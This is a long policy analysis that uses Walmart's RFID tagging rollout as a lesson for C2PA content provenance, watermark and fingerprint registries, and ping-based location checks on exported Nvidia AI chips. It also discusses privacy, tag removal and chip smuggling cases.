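Walmart announced its tagging mandate in June 2003 and began its trial with eight suppliers ten months later, according to Gilmore's timeline. By then the first hundred suppliers had nine months left before their deadline, so many had to order equipment before the trial could show which of their products a reader would pick up. A test before the announcement would have cost little by comparison, but it would have needed to include products whose tags were hard to read.

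### Liquids, metal and full pallets

A reader has to send a retail tag enough power through the air to activate it. The tags in Walmart's programme use radio waves at around 900 megahertz, which cardboard, paper and dry cloth barely affect. Water absorbs these waves, so a tag on the far side of a carton of shampoo may receive too little power to respond. Metal reflects them, and a metal surface directly behind a tag also cancels much of the field at the antenna. As a result, a tag stuck flat on a tin may not respond even to a reader right beside it.

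Engineers had partial remedies from the start. Foam lifts the tag off the metal, and a better position on the carton may leave some air behind the tag. A conveyor belt carries cartons past the reader one by one so they don't shield each other. But each remedy takes money or labour, and somebody has to find the right one for each package.

The read rate is the share of tags that a reader detects in one pass. A rate that sounds good for single cartons can be poor for a whole pallet, because the count is complete only if the reader detects every carton. Suppose that each of the 20 cartons on the pallet in the earlier example is missed or detected independently of the others.

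| Read rate per carton | Chance that all 20 cartons answer | Cartons missed on 100 pallets |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 2 |
| 99% | 82% | 20 |
| 95% | 36% | 100 |
| 90% | 12% | 200 |

If scanners read 95 per cent of carton tags, nearly two in three complete pallets look short. A clerk who investigates the first dozen alarms and finds every carton in place will ignore the next one, even if cartons are missing.

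One hard-to-read product can prevent a complete reading of a mixed pallet. Suppose 15 cartons hold paper towels, with a read rate of 99.9 per cent, and five hold tinned soup, with a read rate of 80 per cent. The average is about 95 per cent, but the chance of reading every carton is 32 per cent, and nearly all the misses are soup. Reading the pallet again helps less than one might expect, because a tag hidden behind tins stays hidden.

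For this reason, an average read rate over easy-to-read goods predicts little. The eight companies in Walmart's trial included Unilever, Gillette and Nestlé Purina PetCare, whose products include shampoo, razor blades and tinned pet food, but each company tagged only a few of its products. A useful trial would have started with soup and shampoo and published a read rate for each.

### The change of tag generation

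The tags that suppliers bought for the January 2005 deadline were already becoming obsolete. The first generation came in two main, incompatible designs from rival makers. In December 2004, EPCglobal, the GS1 unit in charge of the standard, approved a single replacement, Gen 2. Gen 2 tags could be read faster and worked better when several readers operated close together, as they do along a row of dock doors.

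In April 2006 Walmart said it would refuse first-generation tags on pallets and cases after 30 June. A supplier that had met the original deadline got about 18 months of use out of its system and had less than three months to use up its tags. Some readers could handle second-generation tags after a software update, but the tags themselves could not be updated. Suppliers that had waited, like those DC Velocity described in 2005, avoided the replacement costs that prompt suppliers paid.

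Walmart was right to switch, because two incompatible designs would have caused permanent problems. But it should not have set the first deadline when a better standard was only weeks from approval. Suppliers learned that complying early meant paying twice, which probably made the next 200, due to start in January 2006, less willing to comply.

### Approved tags for each kind of goods

When tagging returned to clothing, retailers stopped asking each supplier to work out the radio engineering. The RFID Lab, which began at the University of Arkansas and later moved to Auburn University, tests tag designs in a chamber that shuts out stray radio signals. Its staff measure how much power a design needs before it responds and how strong the response is, at different frequencies and angles, on different materials and close to other tags. They compare the results with the minimum performance that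 each category of goods needs in a shop. Retailers then publish lists of the designs that passed in each category, and suppliers buy from those lists.

The arrangement moved testing from thousands of suppliers to one laboratory and helped Walmart decide when a category was ready. Dry, soft goods came first, including clothing, which contains almost no water or metal apart from zips and rivets. Health and beauty products still had no tagging date in October 2025, and tags for damp refrigerated cases appeared only that month, 22 years after the first order. Paint is an exception to this rough order of difficulty, as tagging has been required for it since February 2024.

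The lab approves only the tag, so a supplier can still put a good tag in a bad place on the box. The lab also works for the programme whose tags it approves, so a buyer who wants an independent figure has to measure read rates in its own shops. Still, lab approval is the retail practice most worth copying.

### Manifests that fail their check

Software that has the whole file reads a signed manifest the same way every time, without depending on radio waves. Content Credentials can still fail if the checking program does not recognise the signer, does not understand the version, or finds that the file has changed.

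C2PA opened a conformance programme in 2025 to deal with the first of these. The maker of a camera, generator or editing program applies with evidence that the product follows the specification and protects its signing key. If C2PA approves the product, it adds it to a public list, and the maker can get a certificate from one of the issuers on the separate C2PA Trust List. The programme has two levels of key protection, and Google's Pixel 10 phone reached the higher one.

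A sound manifest can look doubtful if its issuer is missing from the checker's list. The IPTC's Metawatch tool sorts the 15 manifests it found into five outcomes.

| Outcome | What it means | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Signature sound, issuer on the tool's list, file unchanged | 13 |
| Modified | Signature sound, but the file changed after signing | 1 |
| Expired | The signing certificate had run out | 1 |
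| Untrusted issuer | Manifest sound, but the issuer is not on the tool's list | 0 |
| Other invalid | Any other failure | 0 |

None of these outcomes proves fraud. The IPTC says a file is typically modified because a site's delivery network recompresses pictures to make them load faster. It also says untrusted issuers, such as Adobe and Canva, are often legitimate. But Adobe and Canva signed five of the 15 images, and at least three of those five count as valid, so Metawatch's list must have included them at the time of the check. The same picture can pass in one checking tool and fail in another that has an older list.

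Two failures in 15 is 13 per cent, but with so few images the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. Even a 2 per cent rate would be a problem for a platform that warned viewers whenever a check failed, because most of the warnings would be about honest pictures. Similarly, at a 95 per cent read rate, most pallets that appeared short would be complete. A platform should therefore report "modified" and "expired" results in those terms and reserve warnings for more serious problems.

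Expired certificates have a known remedy. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in a review also titled *Content Credentials*, describe how a time-stamping service ties the signature to a dated token, which lets a checker see that the maker signed the file while the certificate was still valid. A rule on AI-made media could require this token.

The specification changes quickly. In March 2026, Wersényi and Koech called version 2.2 the latest. By September, Tiltack, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable*, were citing version 2.4. Pinterest's failure to recognise Gemini's pictures shows how this affects software that reads the tags. Unlike Walmart's suppliers, media companies can update their software without throwing anything away. But Walmart could refuse old tags after a certain day, whereas old pictures stay in circulation, so every checker has to keep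 reading every version that any generator has ever used.

A test before a deadline should use a fixed collection of files from each major signer, covering each version of the specification and including some files with expired certificates and some that have been recompressed. Platforms would run the collection through their own upload systems and publish the results. Indicator's audit was a small version of this test, and it found a mismatch that C2PA's own vetting had not prevented.

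### A camera that signed the wrong picture

Approving the format and key storage would not catch every fault. In August 2025 Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera through a software update. Within weeks a user got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. He used the multiple-exposure mode, which lets a photographer lay a new exposure over an image already on the memory card. He chose a file without credentials as the first image, and the camera put a valid signature on the result.

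The camera's software had signed a composite without checking where the first image came from, although no one had stolen the key and the signature was mathematically sound. Nikon suspended its authentication service in September 2025 and then revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation works quickly because a checker can look up whether a certificate is still valid, but it discredits honest photographers' signed pictures along with the fakes. A lasting repair also requires fixing the camera's software, because the old software would sign the same composite again with a new certificate.

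Testers can find this kind of fault only by trying every camera mode that can produce a file, including those the designers thought irrelevant. That takes longer than checking a manifest's format, and a camera maker hurrying to meet a legal deadline is likely to skip it.

### What a timed reply shows

A ping gives the chip's maximum distance from the landmark server, which is half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. Signals in optical fibre travel at 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Signals in air or a vacuum travel 50% faster, so a regulator worried that an owner might use a private radio link should use 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the maximum distance to 1,500 kilometres.

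Each millisecond of needless delay, from a congested router or an indirect cable, adds 100 kilometres to the radius within which the chip could be. Two networks in Hanoi, for example, might exchange traffic only in Singapore, about 2,200 kilometres away. A ping between two buildings in the same street would then travel 8,800 kilometres and take at least 44 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,400 kilometres. Because delay can only enlarge the circle, the method can fail to prove that a correctly located chip is in the right place, but it does not place a chip wrongly if the landmark's own position is correct and the chip itself sent the reply.

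Several teams have tried this on Nvidia hardware. Avellar and Grunewald describe a demonstration on the H100 as rudimentary but successful. Nvidia had privately demonstrated its version by December 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Nvidia's version times the exchange with servers that the company runs, and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, hopes that a software update could also locate chips already abroad. The H100 demonstration makes that plausible, but Nvidia's signed check does not cover the H100's generation. For now, this makes the chips that smugglers have had the most time to move the hardest to check.

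The most detailed public measurements are in Alpay and Alpay (2026), *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented Nvidia chips from cloud companies and used public measurement networks as landmarks, without help from Nvidia. Their results depended heavily on how close the landmarks were.

- With 168 landmarks and the nearest reply in 0.79 milliseconds, they placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The tightest single circle had a radius of 79 kilometres, and the test rejected all 11 wrong sites they tried.
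- For a V100, an older chip, the nearest usable landmark gave a circle of 298 kilometres, and the estimate fell within 270 kilometres of the declared site. The test again rejected all 11 wrong sites.
- In a sparser run on a machine in Sofia, only 30 of 48 landmarks produced a measurement, and the tightest circle was 3,168 kilometres. The test rejected New York, Mumbai and seven other cities but accepted Reykjavik.

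Two details from the B200 run would matter in any official system. The machine did not answer ordinary pings, so Alpay and Alpay had to send their signals to an open port. One of the 169 landmarks also recorded a reply too fast to be physically possible from its registered position, evidently because that position was wrong. They discarded it because it disagreed with all the others. With only two or three landmarks near a border, there might be no majority to expose such an error.

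### How accurate a border rule has to be

How small a circle must be depends on where the chip is supposed to be. If the landmark is in the same city, the circle must be smaller than the distance from that city to the nearest forbidden territory. The next table applies Alpay and Alpay's three circles to four cities, using approximate straight-line distances and treating China as the forbidden territory.

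| City | Distance to nearest part of China | Reply must arrive within | 79 km circle | 298 km circle | 3,168 km circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 ms | Clear of China | Overlaps | Overlaps |
| Almaty | 270 km | 2.7 ms | Clear of China | Overlaps | Overlaps |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms | Clear of China | Clear of China | Overlaps |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,900 km | 19 ms | Clear of China | Clear of China | Overlaps |

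A landmark in Kuala Lumpur can tolerate a lot of bad routing, but one in Hanoi can tolerate almost none, and one in Bangkok would be useless for checking a chip in Hanoi. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, which is a better use of money than spreading the same servers evenly around the world.

Published figures for the accuracy of pings measure different things. CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which relays an account in Tech Times. The CAIS Action Fund says about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and infers near-perfect accuracy at the country level. That inference holds for Kuala Lumpur but not for Hanoi, because half of all estimates are worse than the median and some of those will be off by more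 than 130 kilometres.

A rule therefore needs a worst-case figure, such as the radius within which a ping can place 99 per cent of the chips that are where they were declared to be, measured at each site. If that radius is shorter than the distance to the border, the ping alone can show that a chip is on the permitted side. If not, the exporter needs another landmark or an inspection.

Even in CSET's best case, a ping locates a chip only to within 20 miles, which is too coarse for some licences. It cannot tell two neighbouring data centres apart, so it cannot confirm compliance with a licence that names a building or customer. It also cannot show whether a chip is in Singapore or in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where many of the region's data centres stand. This imprecision hardly matters in either place for the question Congress cares about most, which is whether the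 chip is in China.

### The objection that location checks are untested at scale

Joseph Hoefer wrote in Tech Policy Press in May 2025 that the Chip Security Act was "not currently a viable solution". The chip industry's trade association has made the same objection. That objection would have been correct about radio tags in 2003, because Walmart had not run its trial, the standard was about to change, and nobody had a reliable way to tag tins and bottles.

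But the tags failed because packages and places varied, not because there were too many tags. Testing more easy cartons would never have revealed the problem. The same distinction applies to chips. If a million chips each answer 100 pings a day, the landmarks handle about 1,160 a second, or 12 a second for each of 100 servers, which is a trivial load. The effect of varied networks between the landmarks and the chips is uncertain, and there the objection has some force. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists as open questions how accurate the method can be in and around controlled countries, how to keep false alarms from disrupting users, and how to include data centres that cut themselves off from the internet for security.

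Chips are nonetheless easier to test than cartons were. There are only a few models, and the chips are stationary and wired. A landmark can query the same chip a thousand times and keep the fastest reply, which removes delays from temporary congestion but not from a consistently slow route. If 1 per cent of a million lawful chips sat behind routes like the one through Singapore, the system would flag the same 10,000 chips every day, and the ten extra staff that CBO assumes for BIS could not visit them all.

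The industry can fairly demand a regional trial, though not proof at global scale, before a deadline applies to everyone. CSET recommends something close to this: an initial period in which each company uses its own method, after which BIS decides whether to mandate one. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise adds a useful condition, that any method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. BIS would also have to set a common way of measuring the results, or it won't be able to compare them.

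### A trial that would answer it

The number of data centres in the trial matters more than the number of chips. Chips in the same building share a network connection, so if one has a slow route, they all do. Nvidia's tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but if they stood in 50 buildings, the trial would amount to only 50 independent tests. If a test succeeds at all *n* sites, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For 50 sites, that limit is 6 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent takes about 300 sites, which should include places near a border, like Hanoi, as well as big hubs like Singapore.

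The organisers also need to know where the chips really are. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that would work here, in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and the owner has to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this is a small burden, since data centres already replace about nine of every 2,000 chips each year because of faults. CSET considers mailing in chips too insecure for a permanent system, but the owners in a trial are volunteers with little reason to cheat.

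Alpay and Alpay's wrong sites show how to test for missed cases. The organisers would give the testers a false address for some of the chips, ideally just across the nearest border from the true one, and see whether the system rejects it. That is much harder than detecting a false address on another continent. Deliberate evasion needs separate tests by people paid to defeat the system.

Twenty landmarks in Southeast Asia at $25,000 each would cost a modest $500,000 a year, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software development would cost under $1 million. They say the method could be in place in about a year. A year-long trial would also capture seasonal and accidental network disruptions, such as a ship's anchor cutting an undersea cable and forcing traffic onto longer routes for weeks.

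BIS should publish four numbers for each country: the share of chips that responded, the 99 per cent radius, the number of false alarms per thousand chips, and the share of false addresses that the system rejected. Publishing the raw timings would let outsiders check the arithmetic. Alpay and Alpay made this possible by recording a public identifier for each set of measurements. Nvidia could already supply much of this data from its own tool, but no outside party has checked the tool's figures.

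Results would probably differ by country, as tag performance differed by product. Malaysia and Thailand should pass with a modest number of landmarks. Vietnam and Kazakhstan may need a landmark on every large network, or regular inspections instead. BIS could then set a date for each country as it passes, the way Walmart eventually set dates for jeans before it set any for shampoo.

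## Plan for tags being removed

Trials measure tags that are still in place, but in daily use many tags disappear, for reasons that call for different responses. A shopper who cuts the label off her new jeans has a right to do so because she owns them. A platform that shrinks a photograph to save bandwidth loses the manifest by accident. A smuggler takes the maker's label off a server to hide what it is.

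Shoppers should be able to remove a tag easily, and nobody should need it after the sale. Tags also get lost by accident, so there should be a second copy of the record that can replace the first. When someone removes a tag to deceive others, a second copy helps only if that person cannot remove it too, so investigators also need some evidence that does not come from the tag. These remedies can conflict, because a tag that survives every accident will also be hard for its owner to remove.

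### Tags in sweaters and on razor blades

Walmart's first order hardly affected shoppers because they do not take pallets home. The dispute over privacy began with clothes in March 2003, three months before that order. The Italian fashion company Benetton planned to tag 15 million garments, according to RFID Journal's *Benetton to Tag 15 Million Items*. In a joint press release, Benetton and the tag's maker, Philips Electronics, promised devices "imperceptible to the wearer" that would stay in garments "throughout their lifetime", as the legal news service Out-Law reported.

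A small American campaign group, Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering (CASPIAN), called for a worldwide boycott. Its founder, Katherine Albrecht, argued that Benetton could store a sweater's serial number with the buyer's name and credit card details. Any reader the wearer later passed could pick up the number, and anyone with access to the database could look up the name. A barcode does not allow this, since every sweater of the same model has the same barcode. Her scenario required a reader within about three feet and a copy of Benetton's sales records. Even without the records, a shop could notice that the same sweater came in every week.

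Philips answered that shops could disable the tags after a sale, although its own press release had presented permanence as an advantage. Benetton said it had not put tags in any clothes and had not yet studied whether it could use them. In eWeek's *Benetton on RFID and Privacy Worries*, marketing director Mauro Benetton said the company would continue its tests but would let customers remove the tags.

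Gillette drew a second boycott the same year. It put tags in packets of razor blades, which shoplifters take more often than most supermarket goods. In a Tesco store in Cambridge, a shelf triggered a camera when somebody picked up a packet. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted Albrecht's complaint that the company was photographing shoppers without their knowledge or consent. Walmart cancelled its own shelf trial in Brockton, Massachusetts, in July 2003. Press reports credited the privacy campaigners, but Walmart would not comment on that. Its spokesman said only that the shelf "was never completely installed", according to Snopes.

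Marks & Spencer, the British clothing and food chain, was more careful. InternetNews' *U.K. Retailer Tests Smart Tags on Clothing* describes conspicuous tags that shoppers could ask staff to remove, and readers that ran only after closing time. Despite these measures, CASPIAN wanted this trial stopped too. Marks & Spencer lost almost nothing by offering to remove the tags, because staff had finished counting a garment once somebody bought it. Gillette could not have let shoppers opt out of its camera, because thieves could have opted out too.

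### Disabling the tag at the till

Campaigners and engineers also discussed a tag that the shop could switch off for good. The reader at the till sends the tag a "kill" command with a password, and the chip stops responding to readers. Without the password, anybody with a reader could disable the tags on a shop's whole stock, so every till needs the right password for every tag it handles. The shopper also cannot see whether the command worked, as she could if she tore off a label.

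Killing a tag also makes it useless to its owner. According to RFID Journal's *A Bit of Privacy*, shoppers would lose the ability to return goods without a receipt, find lost belongings, and use appliances such as washing machines that recognise what is in them. Manufacturers would lose information about the quality of returned goods. Most of these uses were predictions, and few shoppers in the 2000s had a refrigerator that could read a tag. Returns were the nearest to practical use, since a shop needs only its own reader and sales records to recognise an item it sold.

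Losing the tags' use in recycling was more serious, because recycling benefits people other than the owner. The European Union hoped the technology would help fight counterfeits and manage electronic waste, hazardous materials and end-of-life products, according to the law blog Grahnlaw (2009). A recycling plant could use a tag to learn what an old appliance contains, but only if the shop had left the tag working ten years earlier.

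The European Commission tried to reconcile the two aims in its *Commission Recommendation of 12.5.2009 on the implementation of privacy and data protection* (2009). It advised shops to tell customers about tags and to remove or disable them at the till, immediately and free of charge, unless the customer agreed to keep them, according to RFID Journal's *European Commission Issues RFID Privacy Recommendations* (2009). This default applied only where an assessment found that a working tag was likely to threaten privacy, according to McGuireWoods' *Radio Frequency Identification*. Retailers made the assessment themselves, so a company that wanted to leave its tags on also judged whether they threatened privacy. The recommendation was addressed to the 27 member states and was not binding on shops.

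Walmart chose removable labels for its jeans and underwear in 2010. It asked suppliers not to sew tags into the clothes and paid some of their costs, the Associated Press reported. Albrecht objected that the tags could not be turned off, so someone could track them even after they were thrown away. She also feared that shops would read the radio chips in some border states' new driving licences and link them to purchases.

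Walmart's chief privacy officer, Zoe Strickland, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2010) that the company's scanners read only the programme's own tags and could not read through wallets. She said anyone who scanned a discarded tag would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what the person had bought. That last answer was weak, since ordinary software can turn a tag's number back into a product number. The shopper is protected because the number does not name her and because she has thrown the tag away instead of wearing it.

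Walmart has extended item tags to more kinds of merchandise since 2020, so the privacy dispute evidently did not block them. This may be because shoppers can remove the labels, or because most shoppers never cared.

Accidentally losing a tag does little harm in a shop. If one falls off a pair of jeans, a clerk can identify the product from its barcode and attach a new tag. The new serial number will differ, but that doesn't matter for counting stock.

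### Why pictures lose their manifests

A shop no longer needs a tag once the customer pays, but a manifest becomes useful only after the file has left its maker, so losing a manifest after that point does more harm than losing a shop tag after the sale.

When somebody uploads a photograph, the platform usually decodes it, makes compressed copies in several sizes and discards the rest of the file, including the manifest. Copying the manifest into the new files would not be enough, because its hash would not match them. The platform would have to write a new manifest that describes the resizing and sign it with its own certificate. A platform therefore strips manifests, without anyone deciding to, unless its engineers do this extra work.

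Some of the deletion is deliberate and protects people. Cameras and phones often record a photograph's exact location in its metadata, and many users do not know this. Deleting all metadata keeps those users from publishing their home address, but it also removes the manifest.

Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's technology review, cites a June 2026 test of nine major platforms in which only three accepted signed files automatically. The others ran into limits on file transfers, moderation procedures, or old publishing systems that strip metadata. Indicator's audit tested a later step, whether platforms show a label.

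A platform can repair much of this without sending larger files to its users. It can keep one copy of the original manifest on its own servers and link to it beside each picture, so viewers download it only if they want the picture's history. This does not help once the picture leaves the platform.

### People who need to remove a record

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* explains why removing a tag is sometimes legitimate. A manifest can contain the precise location where somebody took a picture and details about who took it. Some creators want their names on everything they publish, but others want to stay anonymous. The C2PA's specification lets users redact some kinds of assertion but not others. The C2PA advises toolmakers to leave the choice to creators and publishers, but a company that builds a product on the standard can ignore that advice. In its own assessment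 of possible harms, the C2PA concedes that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases, and that governments might misuse the system.

*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells an example from the human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports rules on AI transparency. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports the standard because her foreign distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. Later she films evidence of wrongdoing by a company and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. Her files may identify her even though she has not used AI.

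A witness can strip the manifest from her footage, as newsrooms do to protect a source. But soft bindings are designed to recover stripped manifests, and the software works the same way whether a careless platform or a frightened witness removed them. If her program also embedded a watermark and sent a copy of the manifest to a registry, a stranger who finds the footage could recover her name.

Anonymous content will also be trusted less as the scheme succeeds. The World Privacy Forum notes that a missing record can lower the trust that software assigns to a file. If a missing manifest becomes a warning, as the IPTC hopes, honest anonymous footage will look suspicious.

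A rule can avoid much of the conflict by separating how a file was made from who made it. The European marking duty concerns only whether a machine generated the content. A generator's certificate identifies the product, so the company that makes it can meet the duty without recording anything about the user. A rule on soft bindings could require the registry to store only the tool and the AI statement by default, and to delete a name or location when the person concerned asks. The filmmaker could then leave the watermark in place, since it would lead only to the name of her editing program.

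### How a watermark or fingerprint finds a lost manifest

The C2PA's supporters call a manifest backed by both kinds of soft binding a durable Content Credential. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend the combination to protect against loss. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* says that each of the three parts makes up for weaknesses in the others.

If a checking program finds no manifest, it tries to read the short identifier in the watermark and send it to the registry using C2PA's standard request. If it cannot read the watermark, it searches by fingerprint.

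The program has to know what to look for. On 16 September 2026 the C2PA's list of approved methods had 53 entries, 44 of them watermarks. If the program does not know who made a picture, it would have to check for all 44. Even if each check gave a false alarm on only one unmarked picture in a thousand, the program would wrongly flag about 4.3 per cent of unmarked pictures, assuming the errors are independent.

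Kazempourradi and colleagues published the most detailed public test of these methods in October 2026. They work for the company Original Pictures Technologies and ranked only methods whose licences allow commercial use, though they measured some others for comparison.

The watermark tests used 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short videos. The testers hid a random identifier in every item, put the items through 32 kinds of routine handling, such as compression, resizing and cropping, and tried to read the identifier back. They also ran the same detectors on unmarked items. The three image watermarks below show the choice a registry faces.

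| Image watermark | Length of identifier | Read back exactly after ordinary JPEG compression | Average over 14 kinds of handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, default strength | 256 bits | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| TrustMark-Q, default strength | 61 bits | 100% | 85.2% |
| WAM, weaker of two settings | 32 bits | 91.8% | 82.8% |

PixelSeal had the best balance of picture quality, robustness, speed and cost, though at a slightly lower strength than the one in the table. At its default strength it preserved 99.8 per cent of the bits after compression, but one wrong bit in 256 makes the identifier wrong. A checker that already has a candidate record can instead accept the picture if at least 167 of the 256 bits agree. Every marked picture passed that test, and an unmarked one would pass by chance about six times in ten million. But someone with a stripped file has no candidate, and comparing the file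 with a million registered identifiers would produce about 0.6 false matches on average for every unmarked picture.

TrustMark includes spare bits that correct reading errors, which explains its perfect score after compression. Its detectors reported an identifier in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images, depending on the version. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise checkers to test for an expected identifier instead of trusting the detector alone. Looking up the identifier in a registry would also catch nearly all of these false detections, because 61 bits allow about 2.3 quintillion identifiers and a random one would almost never belong to one of ten million registered pictures.

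Short identifiers lack that protection. WAM's 32 bits allow 4.3 billion identifiers, so with ten million pictures registered, a random reading would match one of them about once in 430 tries. AudioSeal, the best audio watermark in the ranking, carries only 16 bits, which allow 65,536 identifiers. A registry with more recordings than that has to give some of them the same identifier.

The watermarks differed most in how well they survived cropping. After a crop to half the width and height, WAM preserved 96 per cent of its bits, while several others did no better than guessing. Price hardly matters, since embedding the cheapest suitable image watermark in a billion one-megapixel pictures would cost about $2,500.

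### The fingerprint results

Kazempourradi and colleagues built a fingerprint registry of 98,985 product photographs. They changed 2,000 of the registered photographs in 35 ways each and searched for the originals, allowing at most one false match per ten million comparisons.

| Fingerprint | Changed copies matched to the right original | Open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | 75.5% | No |
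| SSCD | 71.2% | No |
| DINOv2-B | 65.0% | Yes |
| PDQ, from Meta | 49.5% | Yes |
| ISCC, an international standard | 42.7% | Yes |

Every method worked almost perfectly after compression, resizing and brightness adjustments, which are the changes platforms make to uploads. But when users shared pictures as part of a screenshot, the best fingerprint recognised 18 per cent of them and the best one open to commercial use recognised 4 per cent, because most of a screenshot is other content.

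Near-copies caused most of the false matches. The product catalogue contained the same artwork on phone cases for different models, and a fingerprint cannot identify which listing a copy came from. When Kazempourradi and colleagues left these duplicates in, the methods that still worked found only about 17 to 24 per cent of the changed copies at a comparable threshold. A news agency would have the same problem if it registered ten frames that a photographer took within a second. The remedy is to group such pictures under one record, which made more difference than the choice of fingerprint.

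False matches also become more likely as a registry grows. To limit them to one search in a hundred, a registry of ten million pictures would need a false match rate of one per billion comparisons, which is lower than the benchmark could measure.

Watermarks and fingerprints together recovered 69 per cent of the changed image copies. That figure gives equal weight to mild and severe changes, so the share for ordinary uploads should be higher and the share for screenshots much lower. Fingerprints did better than watermarks on sound but worse on video. Anyone who installs both methods should also compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, because the watermark alone moved the ISCC fingerprint of 62 per cent of images too far from the original to match.

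A watermark's reading can depend on which computer reads it. Two types of processor converted the colours of the same video differently, which flipped one or two bits in two of 13 files. A rule that relies on exact readings should specify how colours are converted.

These results concern accidents, but tags can also be attacked deliberately. Researchers have proved that a determined attacker can remove the usual kind of invisible watermark. Others have shown that attackers can make one picture's fingerprint match another's, so somebody could attach a trusted newspaper's record to a fake. Researchers have also rebuilt recognisable pictures from some fingerprints, so a registry that publishes the fingerprint of a private photograph may be publishing a rough version of the photograph.

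### RAND's warning about promises

*The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (RAND, 2024) was published before most of these tools existed, in response to a White House order that invoked watermarks as a way to make AI output safe and trustworthy. It argued that enthusiasm for watermarks was hiding practical obstacles that had already kept them from being widely used for older purposes such as tracking digital content and managing copyright. Something similar happened in retail, where Walmart announced dates before its trial.

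According to Rubin Lake, a later RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, warns against promising more security than these systems can deliver, since a record of origin does not make the content accurate. Rubin Lake also cites a formal analysis of the C2PA's specifications, which found that they do not meet their own security goals and may mislead people who rely on them too early.

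The standard's supporters have an answer to part of this. The C2PA does not offer its records as proof of truth, and durable credentials are meant to deal with stripping. But the Content Authenticity Initiative describes the result as "permanent, immutable provenance", and RAND is right about that wording, because a method that recovers 69 per cent of altered copies is not permanent. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* more defensibly recommends that platforms show users how much confidence each signal deserves. A valid signature would rank high, and a fingerprint match from a large registry would rank lower.

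RAND's criticism is strongest against using provenance to catch liars and much weaker against using it to label honest files. Most people who post an AI picture do not remove its label, and if a platform drops the label, a soft binding can restore it. Someone who wants to deceive can use a tool that adds no mark, which leaves no label to recover. An investigator then has to check the account that posted the picture, ask what other witnesses saw, and compare the scene with known photographs. Legal bans on removing labels may restrain identifiable companies, but they are hard to enforce against a person posting under a false name.

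### Labels on smuggled servers

Servers and chips carry printed labels with the maker's name and a serial number, which auditors can read to count equipment. American investigators have found smugglers tampering with these labels. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsor the Chip Security Act, described the cases in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the U.S. Senate (2026) published in March.

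In Operation Gatekeeper, authorities broke up a ring that bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who stand in for the real customer, and removed the manufacturer's labels before trying to ship the chips to China. In an unsealed indictment, US prosecutors allege that Super Micro's co-founder and others built dummy servers and put the labels from the real ones on them to fool auditors. In Singapore, officials raided more than 20 locations and charged three people with falsifying paperwork for chips officially bound for Malaysia.

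Cotton and Huizenga want their bill passed, and the claims in an indictment have yet to be tested in court. Still, in these accounts, criminal investigations and raids exposed the smugglers, and no inspector is credited with doing so by counting labels. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said his agency catches significant smuggling but fears it is "just the tip of the iceberg".

An auditor could have each chip sign a fresh random number with the key in its silicon, instead of reading the sticker on the case. A dummy server could not produce the signature because it has no such key. Nvidia's daily signed check shows the method works in ordinary operation, but that check does not cover older chips such as the H100, which an auditor would have to test another way.

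According to Harapan Daily, American authorities hide trackers in suspect shipments. A smuggler can remove a visible label but does not know which shipments contain a tracker. If the law required a tracker in every box, smugglers would know about them too, so trackers suit shipments that officials already suspect and cannot replace a general check.

Chip owners also have honest reasons to remove equipment. Data centres replace about nine of every 2,000 chips a year because of faults, which would be 4,500 a year among a million exported chips. If BIS treated each replacement as a suspected diversion, its ten new employees would each have 450 false alarms a year to investigate, on top of any real smuggling cases. Owners could prevent most of these by reporting the serial number when they remove a chip and keeping the faulty part for a random inspection. An owner who reinstalls a server and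 forgets the reporting software would also cause a false alarm, which a phone call should settle.

The pattern of silence also helps distinguish smuggling from faults. Faults would silence about 12 chips a day out of a million, scattered over many sites. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers sometimes move only a handful of chips and sometimes ship 10,000 at once. If 10,000 chips went silent together, they would stand out, although a power cut could look the same for a few hours. Small shipments would go unnoticed among the faults.

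Transformer reports that investigations have found smuggling typically happens in transit. Many diverted chips may therefore never send a first report, so BIS should set a deadline for each delivered chip's first report and follow up on any that miss it.

### Which remedy fits which removal

| Who removes the tag | Why | Remedy | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Privacy, by right | Visible label that tears off | Good: Walmart has used it since 2010 and has extended item tagging repeatedly |
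| Shop, at the till | Shopper's privacy | Command that disables the tag | Mixed: it ends tracking, but also ends uses in returns and recycling, and the shopper cannot see that it worked |
| Filmmaker or newsroom | Safety of a person | Redaction, and registries that store no names by default | Weak: the C2PA allows partial redaction and concedes that the information may remain accessible |
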